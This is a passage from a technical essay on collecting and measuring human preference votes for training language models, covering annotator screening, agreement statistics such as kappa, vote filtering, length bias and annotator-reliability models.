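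Many participants skipped the ends of responses, especially the responses they rejected. Participants who agreed with each other had not read a noticeably larger share of the text than those who disagreed, so skipping did not seem to reduce agreement. But three people who stop early can agree on a response whose last paragraph contains a serious error. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts, which would detect skipping even when the votes are unanimous.

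In a pilot study of mouse tracking, 20 of 68 participants commented on the tracking, and seven of them complained, mainly that it slowed them down. The blurred text may also have changed how people read. Recording the time spent on each pair is easier and doesn't affect reading, but it provides much less information.

### Whether screening narrows taste

The main objection to choosing annotators who agree with the researchers is that it can produce agreement by excluding people with other tastes. Suppose half of AlpacaFarm's applicants would match the researchers on 80 percent of pairs, and the other half, who are equally careful but prefer shorter answers, would match them on 60 percent. At the pass rates above, the first group would outnumber the second by nearly six to one among those who pass. A more accurate test can make the problem worse, since a 100-pair test would exclude almost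 everyone in the second group.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT offers some evidence against the objection. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The team favored applicants who agreed with the researchers' rankings and their labels for sensitive content, with a flexible cutoff of 75 percent agreement on each. Applicants also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize offensive speech. The team then hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening.

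The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and the unscreened group 77.3 percent. The margins of error were about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If screening had mainly selected people with similar tastes, the screened group should have agreed more. Perhaps people chosen for their sensitivity to harmful content notice more things to disagree about. The suppliers may also have done some screening before OpenAI saw anyone.

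The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, an older model, at about the same rate as the screened group. But this was an easy choice, since annotators in OpenAI's main evaluation preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. People with quite different tastes could have agreed on it.

In another test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the remaining group. Individual taste therefore seems to have had only a modest effect. But all five groups came from OpenAI's own annotators, so the test provides little evidence about the people rejected in screening. A survey of 19 annotators found that most were under 35 and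 came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

AlpacaFarm had no unscreened group to compare with. A project can create one cheaply by sending a few hundred of its pairs to people who have not taken the test. If these people agree with each other but often differ from the regular annotators, the test has probably selected annotators for their taste.

### Removing annotators, and chatbot use

Removing someone partway through a project raises the same problem. Dubois and colleagues dropped their outlier annotator for agreeing with GPT-4 only about half the time, as someone clicking at random would. But a person whose tastes differ from GPT-4's could also agree with it that rarely. To tell the two apart, the team could have shown the annotator a hundred earlier pairs again after a few weeks, which would have cost $30 at 30 cents a vote. Someone who clicks at random repeats about half of their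 earlier choices, while someone with unusual but stable preferences repeats many more.

The removal also affects any later comparison between people and GPT-4. If 15 annotators each agree with GPT-4 65 percent of the time and a sixteenth does so 50 percent of the time, dropping the sixteenth raises average agreement by about one percentage point. That is a small change, but a project that repeatedly removed the person who agreed least with GPT-4 could make GPT-4 look like an excellent substitute for human annotators.

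It is also unclear whether removing annotators helps training. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the votes of annotators with lower agreement, their reward model did not improve. They had already fired the worst performers, so the result applies only to the weaker annotators who remained. Removing someone who answers at random is still well justified, but the case is much weaker for someone who is merely below average.

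Screening out annotators who rarely agree with GPT-4 also can't catch someone who pastes each pair into GPT-4 and copies its choice. That person would have had the highest agreement score in AlpacaFarm. Comparing annotators with each other wouldn't have helped much either, because GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a fourth person.

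Wang and colleagues banned annotators from using language models, but such a ban has to be enforced. Reviewers can inspect annotators' written justifications, though a chatbot can write those too. A project could also check for unusually high agreement with a particular chatbot, as well as unusually low agreement. If most people match the chatbot on about 65 percent of pairs and one person matches it on 95 percent, that person may be copying. Reading records could support the suspicion, for example by showing that the person rarely looks at the responses for long. An annotator who uses a different chatbot would be harder to catch, so the project would have to compare votes with those of several chatbots.

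## Measuring how far annotators agree

An agreement rate helps a project decide how far to trust a single vote. To calculate one, the project needs at least two independent votes on some pairs. The rate depends on which pairs have those votes, who voted on them and how the project counts matches. The same votes can give 61 percent on one measure and 66 percent on another.

### Laying out the overlap

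In the simplest design, the same people annotate every item. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two annotators check the same 200 items from a test of how chatbots use remembered preferences, so neither could look worse just because their items were harder. But this design suits only small sets. At AlpacaFarm's pace, each annotator would have needed about 100 hours to judge all 10,000 training pairs.

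A cheaper design, which AlpacaFarm and OpenAI's summarization project both used, collects one vote on most pairs and several on a shared subset. AlpacaFarm's 648 cross-annotated pairs are about 4 percent of its evaluation pairs. The subset should be a random sample, or its agreement rate won't apply to the other pairs. Annotators also shouldn't know which pairs are in it, since they might take more care over those pairs. With two votes on each pair, an agreement rate of 70 percent has a standard error of 4.6 points for 100 pairs and 2.3 points for 400.

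The third option is to use different people on each pair. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, a 2025 study of interfaces that AI systems design for individual requests, used 428 annotators, with three on each pair. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 people to rate single responses for an Nvidia dataset. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three ratings were more than two points apart on a five-point scale. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, so about one in five needed the extra two.

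Large pools limit each person's influence, but any two members rarely judge the same material. In HelpSteer2, two annotators chosen at random would have shared less than one response on average, so their agreement is unknown. Smaller pools make it possible to compare two annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three votes on each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports from a pool of 16 experts. If the work was spread evenly, any two experts had about 140 pairs in common. The equivalent figure in AlpacaFarm is about 37, so an estimate of the agreement between two particular people has a standard error of around eight percentage points.

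Few projects collect more than five votes per item. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is an exception, with 25 ratings on each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. With 25 votes on a pair, one could usually tell whether people are evenly divided or lean three to one. Four votes are often too few to tell, because an evenly divided population produces a 3–1 or 4–0 split 62.5 percent of the time.

### Pairwise and leave-one-out agreement

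Pairwise agreement is the chance that two annotators, picked at random from those who judged a pair, chose the same response. If *a* of the *K* annotators chose response A and *b* chose response B, it is

$$P = \frac{a(a-1)+b(b-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

A project averages this over all its cross-annotated pairs.

Leave-one-out agreement compares each vote with the majority of the others:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,v_i = \text{majority of the other } K-1 \text{ votes}\,\right]$$

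Here *v*ᵢ is one annotator's vote, and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Four votes can split in only three ways. If the votes are AAAA, every vote matches the other three, so the score is 100 percent. If they are AAAB, removing any A leaves AAB, whose majority is A, so all three A votes match. Removing the B leaves AAA, so the B vote doesn't match, and the score is 75 percent. If they are AABB, removing an A leaves ABB, whose majority is B, and removing a B leaves AAB, whose majority is A, so no vote matches and the score is 0.

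| Split of four votes | Chance of this split if everyone votes at random | Leave-one-out agreement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1/8 | 100% | 100% |
| 3–1 | 1/2 | 75% | 50% |
| 2–2 | 3/8 | 0% | 33% |
| Average for random votes | | 50% | 50% |

Scoring an even split as 0 keeps the average for random votes at 50 percent. If each vote also counted towards the majority it was compared with, people voting at random would score about 69 percent.

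Having four annotators is convenient because, when each is compared with the majority of the others, those three can't tie between two options. With three annotators, the other two often disagree, and *AlpacaEval* then picks one of their answers at random, so the expected score equals pairwise agreement.

### What AlpacaEval's 65.7 percent means

On AlpacaFarm's cross-annotated pairs, human leave-one-out agreement was 65.7 percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. This is well above chance. Because the majority of three people is an unreliable guide to what most people would choose, the figure is not the rate at which an annotator picks the more popular response.

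To correct for this, we need an assumption. Suppose every annotator, on every pair, has the same probability *p* of choosing the response that most people would prefer, and that they vote independently. The majority of three annotators then picks this response with probability

$$m = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The remaining annotator matches that majority if both pick the more popular response or both miss it:

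$$L = pm + (1-p)(1-m)$$

If *L* is 0.657, one annotator picks the more popular response about 74 percent of the time (*p*), and a majority of three does so about 83 percent of the time (*m*). Two annotators would agree with each other with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or about 61 percent of the time.

In reality, some pairs are much easier than others. At the opposite extreme, everyone agrees on 31.4 percent of pairs and people split evenly on the rest. Leave-one-out agreement is again 65.7 percent (0.314 + 0.686 × 0.5), but pairwise agreement is also 65.7 percent. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives a pairwise rate between 61 and 66 percent, provided that annotators are interchangeable and vote independently. The difference matters for budgets, because extra votes would correct many errors in the first case and none in the second.

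A project can tell the two cases apart by counting the pairs on which annotators were unanimous. If *p* is the same for every pair, about 30 percent of pairs should be unanimous, or 195 of AlpacaFarm's 648. In the mixed case, 40 percent should be, or about 259. The votes are public, so anyone can check which figure is closer to the actual count.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' pairwise agreement of 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their votes, but the same reasoning shows that the limit can be higher. If every pair is equally difficult, 71.4 percent agreement corresponds to a *p* of 0.83, and a model that always chose the more popular response would match 83 percent of individual votes. The limit is 71.4 percent only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.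 The paper's own model reached 65.68 percent, and the paper attributes most of the remaining errors to ambiguous pairs, but the agreement rate alone doesn't support that conclusion.

### Kappa and the problem of rare answers

Two people who click at random still agree half the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if annotators chose independently, each option at its overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and uses each one's rates, while Fleiss's kappa handles several annotators and pools their rates.

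When annotators choose between two responses in random order, each position should win about half the time. *P*ₑ is then 0.5, and kappa is 2*P*ₒ − 1. The 16 experts' pairwise agreement of 71.4 percent gives 0.428, the same as the Fleiss's kappa reported in their study.

When one answer is rare, kappa can be close to zero even though annotators agree on almost every item. Lu and colleagues asked two annotators whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One annotator said no to three situations and the other said no to six different ones, so they agreed on 391, or 97.75 percent. Two people who say yes that often would agree 97.77 percent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.010.

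On another question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 percent of the time, but kappa was 0. When both accepted every item, kappa was undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. By contrast, yes and no were both common answers to whether a remembered preference applied, and there 99.25 percent agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. On the low-scoring questions, there were too few objections to show whether the annotators could agree on one, so the low scores don't mean that the annotators were careless.

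These were checks of test materials, but preference votes can have the same problem. Suppose two annotators compare a strong system with a weak one. Each prefers the strong system 90 percent of the time, and they agree on 84 percent of pairs. If the project records votes as "left" or "right", with the systems placed in random order, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.68. If it records the same votes as "strong system" or "weak system", chance agreement is 82 percent and kappa is 0.11. A project that reports kappa should therefore also report the raw agreement and how it labelled the options.

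### How filtering raises the score

When annotators give ratings or degrees of preference, weighted kappa accounts for how far apart their answers are. The common quadratic version penalizes each disagreement by the square of that distance. On a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), votes of −3 and 3 are penalized far more than votes of −1 and 1. However, votes of 1 and 3, which favor the same response, are penalized at least as heavily as votes of −1 and 1, which favor different responses. Weighted kappa therefore doesn't measure how often annotators agree on which response is better.

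In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. To reach 0.706, Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, and their supplier reviewed every rating at least twice and removed the ratings of people who often disagreed with others. They also kept only the three ratings closest to one another, out of as many as five. To reach 0.791, they dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples whose remaining ratings were still more than two points apart. By the end, they and the supplier had excluded about half of all ratings.

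The paper's main text gives one score for the first group of changes, so it doesn't show what each contributed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which covers a companion dataset, offers a better clue because it measured agreement on direct preferences before and after filtering, with the same guidelines and annotators. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. Applying the same filter as HelpSteer3-Preference, which keeps the three closest votes and drops the pair if they are more than two points apart, raised it to 0.843. For example, a pair with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 was dropped because the three closest, −1, 2 and 3, were four points apart. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised kappa to 0.878. Together these steps removed about 30 percent of the pairs.

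Filtering alone raised kappa by 0.35 in the first step, slightly more than all the changes to HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings combined. This suggests that filtering accounted for most of HelpSteer2's gain too, though ratings and preferences may respond differently. To find out whether clearer guidelines help, a project should compare agreement on all votes before and after the change.

An extreme case shows why the filtered score is weak evidence about the annotators. If five people choose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three of them must match, so keeping the three closest votes always gives a unanimous result. Agreement is 100 percent and kappa is 1, even though nobody has read the outputs. With four people, the same method gives 75 percent agreement. Filtering also raises the score on a six-point scale, but by less.

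Agreement is much lower in similar datasets when no ratings are filtered out. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored the ratings that HelpSteer2 had dropped and inferred each person's preference from the difference between their two scores, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair and could call it a tie, weighted kappa was 0.268. The HelpSteer2 figure is also lower than the 0.489 for direct preferences, possibly because scores record preferences less precisely, but the two calculations used different scales and may not cover the same pairs.

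Rare answers may also affect these scores. HelpSteer2's kappa for coherence was only 0.428 after all the filtering. The responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so annotators had few incoherent ones to agree on.

### Comparing published figures

The choice of pairs greatly affects agreement rates, even when two projects use the same measure. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best annotators on the easiest. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports human agreement approaching 80 percent on 300 prompts. Each prompt had answers from two different models, which probably made the choices easier.

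The table groups published results by measure.

| Votes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, screened annotators | Agreement between annotators | 72.6% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Agreement between annotators, without indifferent votes | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, evaluation data | Agreement between annotators, without indifferent votes | 73% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Pairwise agreement | 71.4% |
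| *TaP* | Pairwise agreement | almost 80% |
| *AlpacaEval* | Leave-one-out agreement, four votes | 65.7% |
| Bai and colleagues | Agreement between annotators and researchers | about 63% |
| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* | Fleiss's kappa, ties allowed | 0.525 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Weighted Cohen's kappa, unfiltered | 0.268 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted Cohen's kappa, unfiltered | 0.489 |
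| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted Cohen's kappa, filtered | 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Weighted Cohen's kappa, filtered | 0.890 |

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other between 7 and 11 points more often than AlpacaFarm's. The gap between the reported figures is about 7 points, but only InstructGPT's figure compares annotators with each other. The equivalent for AlpacaFarm is between 61 and 66 percent. This gap doesn't show that InstructGPT had better annotators, since the two projects used different prompts and responses.

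The treatment of ties can matter just as much. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which someone was indifferent. If one comparison in ten had involved indifference, counting them all as disagreements would have lowered agreement from 73 percent to about 66 percent. Ties also make kappa harder to convert into a percentage. A kappa of 0.525 corresponds to 76 percent agreement if there are two equally popular options, but to 72 percent if 10 percent of votes are ties and the rest are evenly divided.

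The two filtered scores at the bottom of the table can be compared with each other, because both datasets used the same filter, but not with unfiltered scores. HelpSteer3-Preference's figure still includes pairs with an average preference of zero, while the 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference excludes them.

### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent.

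Participants who had originally called one answer "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent). Those who had called it "slightly better" chose it again in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent). The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance, although it makes sense that strong preferences would be more stable.

Some of the inconsistencies may also be less serious than they look, because participants could answer "about the same", and a change from a preference to a tie counted as inconsistent. Ties made up 18 percent of the study's main judgments. Someone who answered at random but chose ties at that rate would repeat an earlier preference only 41 percent of the time, so 68 percent is further above chance than it seems.

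Leaving ties aside, a person who chooses their usual favourite 80 percent of the time will repeat a choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such people with the same tastes would also agree with each other only 68 percent of the time, so low agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their tastes differ. To distinguish inconsistency from different tastes, a project can have two people judge the same 200 pairs twice, a few weeks apart. If each person matches their own earlier choices 80 percent of the time but they match each other only 65 percent of the time, they probably have different tastes. If both figures are around 68 percent, inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement.

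Dubois and colleagues imitated this inconsistency by flipping a quarter of their AI annotators' choices at random. That was the lowest rate they tried that made their simulated training show over-optimization, as training on human votes did. They didn't base it on repeated human judgments. An otherwise perfectly consistent annotator with a quarter of its choices flipped at random would repeat itself 62.5 percent of the time. Flipping a fifth would give 68 percent, the rate for the ten people in the 2026 study.

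## Which errors repeated annotation corrects

Agreement rates measure how often annotators differ, but not why. The reason matters when deciding whether to pay for more votes, because extra votes correct some errors and reinforce others.

### Four sources of error

Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain. Response A gives three correct steps. Response B gives a numbered list of ten, including one that uses hot water, which can set the stain. If the guideline puts accuracy first, A is better. An annotator who votes for B after misreading A or clicking the wrong button has made a slip. One who chooses B because they personally like numbered lists shows an individual bias. If most people take length as a sign of thoroughness and skim the later steps, B can win because of a shared bias.

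Other pairs, such as those that differ only in punctuation, give annotators no reason to prefer either output, but AlpacaFarm's answer scale required them to choose one.

| Source of the vote | If the same person votes again | If other people vote |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Usually outvote it |
| Individual bias | Repeats it | Usually outvote it |
| Shared bias | Repeats it | Mostly repeat it, so the worse response looks like a clear winner |
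| No settled preference | May choose either response | Split about evenly, but can still produce a winner by chance |

Whether a vote is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. In the earlier estimate that AlpacaFarm's annotators were right about 74 percent of the time, the right response was the one most people would prefer. By that standard, a large enough majority is always right, and a shared bias can't cause errors. To detect a shared bias, a project needs a different standard, such as the response people would choose if they read everything and checked the facts.

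### How much a majority helps

If each of *K* annotators is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority of an odd number of annotators is right with probability

$$M_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\, p^{\,j}(1-p)^{K-j}$$

The sum adds the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the annotators are right. With five annotators and *p* = 0.74, the chance is 22.2 percent that all five are right, 39.0 percent that exactly four are, and 27.4 percent that exactly three are. The total is 89 percent, compared with 83 percent for three annotators.

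By the same formula, adding annotators makes the majority less accurate when a bias pushes *p* below one half. On pairs like the wine stain, where each annotator is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of five only 32 percent. This happens even though the votes are independent in the sense that annotators don't copy each other, because each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

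Real datasets probably contain both sorts of pairs. The last column of the table shows the results if annotators are right 82.5 percent of the time on four fifths of pairs and 40 percent of the time on the rest, which also averages 74 percent.

| Annotators per pair | Every pair at 74% | Every pair at 40% | Mixture averaging 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 40% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 35% | 81% |
| 5 | 89% | 32% | 83% |
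| 9 | 94% | 27% | 84% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In the mixture, errors are correlated and tend to fall on the same pairs. If one annotator is wrong about a pair, the chance that a second is also wrong rises from 26 to 37 percent. A majority vote corrects an annotator's error only when most of the others avoid it, so correlated errors reduce the gain. If everyone always voted the same way, the majority would be right 74 percent of the time however many people voted. In the mixture, accuracy starts to fall after about ten votes, because further votes correct few errors on the ordinary pairs and keep making the majority more likely to be wrong on the biased ones.

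Agreement rates can't show this. Two annotators would agree on 67 percent of pairs in the mixture, but on about 62 percent if annotators were 74 percent accurate on every pair. The mixture would therefore look more reliable even though its majority vote is less accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found, using the training comparisons that enough people had judged, that one annotator agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, while the most common choice among three annotators agreed with them 77 percent. If the researchers had always been right, three annotators with independent errors would have reached 81 percent. But the researchers often disagreed with one another too. If every annotator and every researcher independently picked the better summary 83 percent of the time, any two of them would agree 72 percent of the time, and a majority of three annotators would match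 a researcher 78 percent of the time, close to the 77 percent observed.

So most of the disagreement over these summaries looks like individual error that extra votes can correct. If people had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, three votes would have brought no gain. But the result doesn't rule out shared bias. OpenAI had trained its annotators to judge as the researchers did, and any taste both groups shared would have counted as correct.

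### Length and lists

Dubois and colleagues found two such tastes in AlpacaFarm. Annotators preferred the longer answer 62 percent of the time and the answer with a list 69 percent of the time. According to *AlpacaEval*, always picking the longer answer matches the human majority on 62.2 percent of the cross-annotated pairs. People who had read both answers did only slightly better, at 65.7 percent.

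Combining votes did not reduce the preference for longer answers, since majorities chose the longer answer about as often as individuals did. If every annotator had favored the longer answer by the same amount on every pair, majorities of three would have chosen it 68 percent of the time instead of 62. More likely, most annotators preferred the longer answer on some pairs and the shorter one on others.

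The preference for longer answers also affected the trained models. Before training on human votes, the average answer was 278 characters long. Best-of-16 sampling raised this to about 570, and PPO to more than 600. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model answered in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO model wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, Germany's first chancellor, the city's mayor. In the human evaluation, the small PPO model scored slightly higher than ChatGPT, with a win rate of 55.1 percent against 52.9. Dubois and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT scored lower because they had told it to keep its answers short. More votes would have made both win rates more precise but would not have removed the advantage of longer answers.

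Longer answers often contain more information, so people may reasonably prefer them, although Dubois and colleagues and the *AlpacaEval* documentation call this preference a bias. One way to separate a preference for length from a preference for information is to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

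Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. So on average people seem to mildly dislike these features, while a model trained on preference data scores responses with more of them higher. This is some evidence that AlpacaFarm's annotators were responding partly to content. It is weaker evidence about length, because the average includes four other features and artificial padding may read worse than an answer that someone wrote to be long.

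Lists were an exception. Reward models strongly favoured them, and differed from the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs, so people must usually have chosen the list as well. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the structured answer won 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer was structured, close to AlpacaFarm's 69 percent. (Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but Wang and colleagues note that the collection also includes labels from AI annotators.)

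Data on individuals also suggests that part of the preference is real. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, ratings were associated with length and formatting at least as strongly as with measures meant to capture the qualities people had said they valued, such as being factual. However, participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comments came from earlier conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more weight.

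If people used length purely as a mental shortcut, their requests probably wouldn't predict their ratings in this way. The result also means that part of the taste for length is individual, so votes from other people can offset it. But Chen and colleagues had a median of only six conversations per person, so they could estimate individual tastes only poorly. Information about the person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11 points.

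AI annotators may favor longer answers more than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a paper on a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice. In 248 of them, people had chosen the more concise answer and GPT-4o the longer one. These cases include only disagreements, so they don't show which length people preferred overall.

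Length seems to be a real preference for some people and some requests, and a bias when people use it as a substitute for checking. Collecting more votes on ordinary pairs can't separate the two. A project could write padded versions of 100 answers and collect three votes comparing each with its original, which would cost $90 at AlpacaFarm's prices. If annotators choose the padded version more than half the time, they are rewarding length itself. The project can also adjust its results for length afterwards. When Stiennon and colleagues did this, the preference for their models' summaries over human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65 percent of the time.

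### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A simple majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. If some are much more accurate than others, a project can get better labels by estimating each person's accuracy from the votes themselves and giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.

The classic method is Dawid-Skene, published in 1979. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan, 2021) describes it as estimating each item's true label and each annotator's error rate together. It usually does this with expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. A project can start by treating the majority label on each pair as provisionally correct and counting how often each annotator matches it. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until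 the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 90 percent of the time, and Ben and Carla 60 percent each. Ana votes for response A, and the other two vote for B. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The votes are four times as likely if A is better, so A has an 80 percent chance of being better, even though B got two of the three votes. This assumes that A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes and that the annotators err independently.

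Reweighting matters much less after a project has screened its annotators. If Ana is right 78 percent of the time and the others 70 percent, the same calculation gives B, the majority's choice, a 61 percent chance, so the result doesn't change. Reweighting would never overturn a majority among three annotators who are each right between 70 and 78 percent of the time.

Shared bias can make the method favor the less accurate annotators. Suppose Ana checks facts while Ben and Carla pick the longer answer. On 60 of 100 pairs the longer answer is better, and all three agree. On the other 40 the shorter answer is better, but Ben and Carla outvote Ana. The first round scores Ben and Carla as 100 percent accurate and Ana as 60 percent, so later rounds give Ana's votes little weight. Ana was right every time, but the method uses only the votes and can't correct the error.

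For pairwise comparisons, developers can also add a reliability term to the Bradley-Terry formula. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use

$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where *β*ₛ is the reliability of annotator *s*. A value of 1 gives the ordinary formula, 0 means random clicking, and −1 means consistently choosing the worse response. When A scores one point higher than B, these annotators choose A 73, 50 and 27 percent of the time respectively. In training, a vote between two equally scored responses moves the scores half as far if the annotator's reliability is 0.5 as it would at 1, and a random clicker's vote doesn't move them at all. Shejole and colleagues estimate the scores and reliabilities together, without a set of pairs whose answers are already known. In their experiments, the method beat earlier ones, with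 the largest gains when there were many spammers.

A single reliability number can hide different kinds of carelessness. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of an annotator. In one, the annotator either pays full attention or clicks at random. In the other, the annotator is less sensitive to differences in quality, as in the formula above. When the scores differ by 1, an annotator who pays attention half the time and a less sensitive annotator with a reliability of 0.5 both pick the better response about 62 percent of the time. When the scores differ by 4, the half-attentive annotator picks it 74 percent of the time and the less sensitive one 88 percent. Mistakes on easy pairs are therefore the best evidence of lapses in attention.

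Other versions try to model which features an annotator tends to favor. In FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues summarize, an annotator sometimes judges by quality and sometimes by an irrelevant feature, such as the response's position on the screen. This works well for screen position, which has nothing to do with quality. Developers could include length in the same way, but they would first have to decide that it is irrelevant, which they can't determine from the votes.

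These models also can't determine scores and reliabilities from the votes alone, because the predicted votes depend only on the product of reliability and score difference. Doubling every score and halving every reliability leaves the predictions unchanged, so developers have to fix the scale. The predictions also stay the same if the sign of every score and every reliability is reversed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which applies such models to reinforcement learning, points out that the reversed solution would train a system to do the opposite of what people want. Developers can avoid this by assuming that most annotators do better than chance, or by including some pairs with known answers. Even then, a careful annotator who prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones could receive a negative reliability, and the method would count their votes in reverse.

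Estimates of reliability also need enough votes per person. AlpacaFarm's cross-annotated pairs provide roughly 170 votes per annotator. If the right answers were known, that would be enough to estimate someone's accuracy with a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with about nine for 25 votes. When votes are few, developers can stabilize the estimates with a prior, an assumption about reliability that the votes then adjust. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotion, uses a prior centred on 83 percent, with roughly the weight of 12 earlier votes. In a simple calculation with that prior, someone who was right on 5 of 10 pairs would get an estimate of 68 percent instead of 50. *E$^3$mo-Bench* cautions that this reliability is an estimate within the model, not an independent measurement of accuracy.

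Dawid-Skene can't be used at all on AlpacaFarm's training data, which has one vote per pair. Chatbot companies face the same problem when they ask ordinary users to choose between two answers, since each user writes their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method that doesn't need overlapping votes. The company generates the two answers with models of unequal quality and tracks how often each user picks the stronger model. In their formula, that probability is

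$$P(\text{stronger}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *μ* is how often a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If *μ* is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 percent of the time, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it 55 percent of the time. Over 50 votes, the standard error is about 7 points, so the company can usually tell these users apart.

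Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, whose attentive choices came from a reward model. With *μ* at 0.74, dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 60 to 64 percent. When both answers came from the same model, *μ* was 0.5 and the filter had no effect, because attentive and careless users both picked each side half the time. The company also has to know *μ*, because a fully attentive user with a *μ* of 0.6 produces the same votes as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a *μ* of 1.

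The method could also reward a shared bias. If the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one without reading will look attentive. The simulation can't show how common this is, since it involved no real users.

### Votes without a preference

Reliability models assume that annotators have a preference and report it with some error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many votes don't express a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers.

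Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for people who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team then classified 44 of these inconsistencies in which the prompt, response and model were identical:

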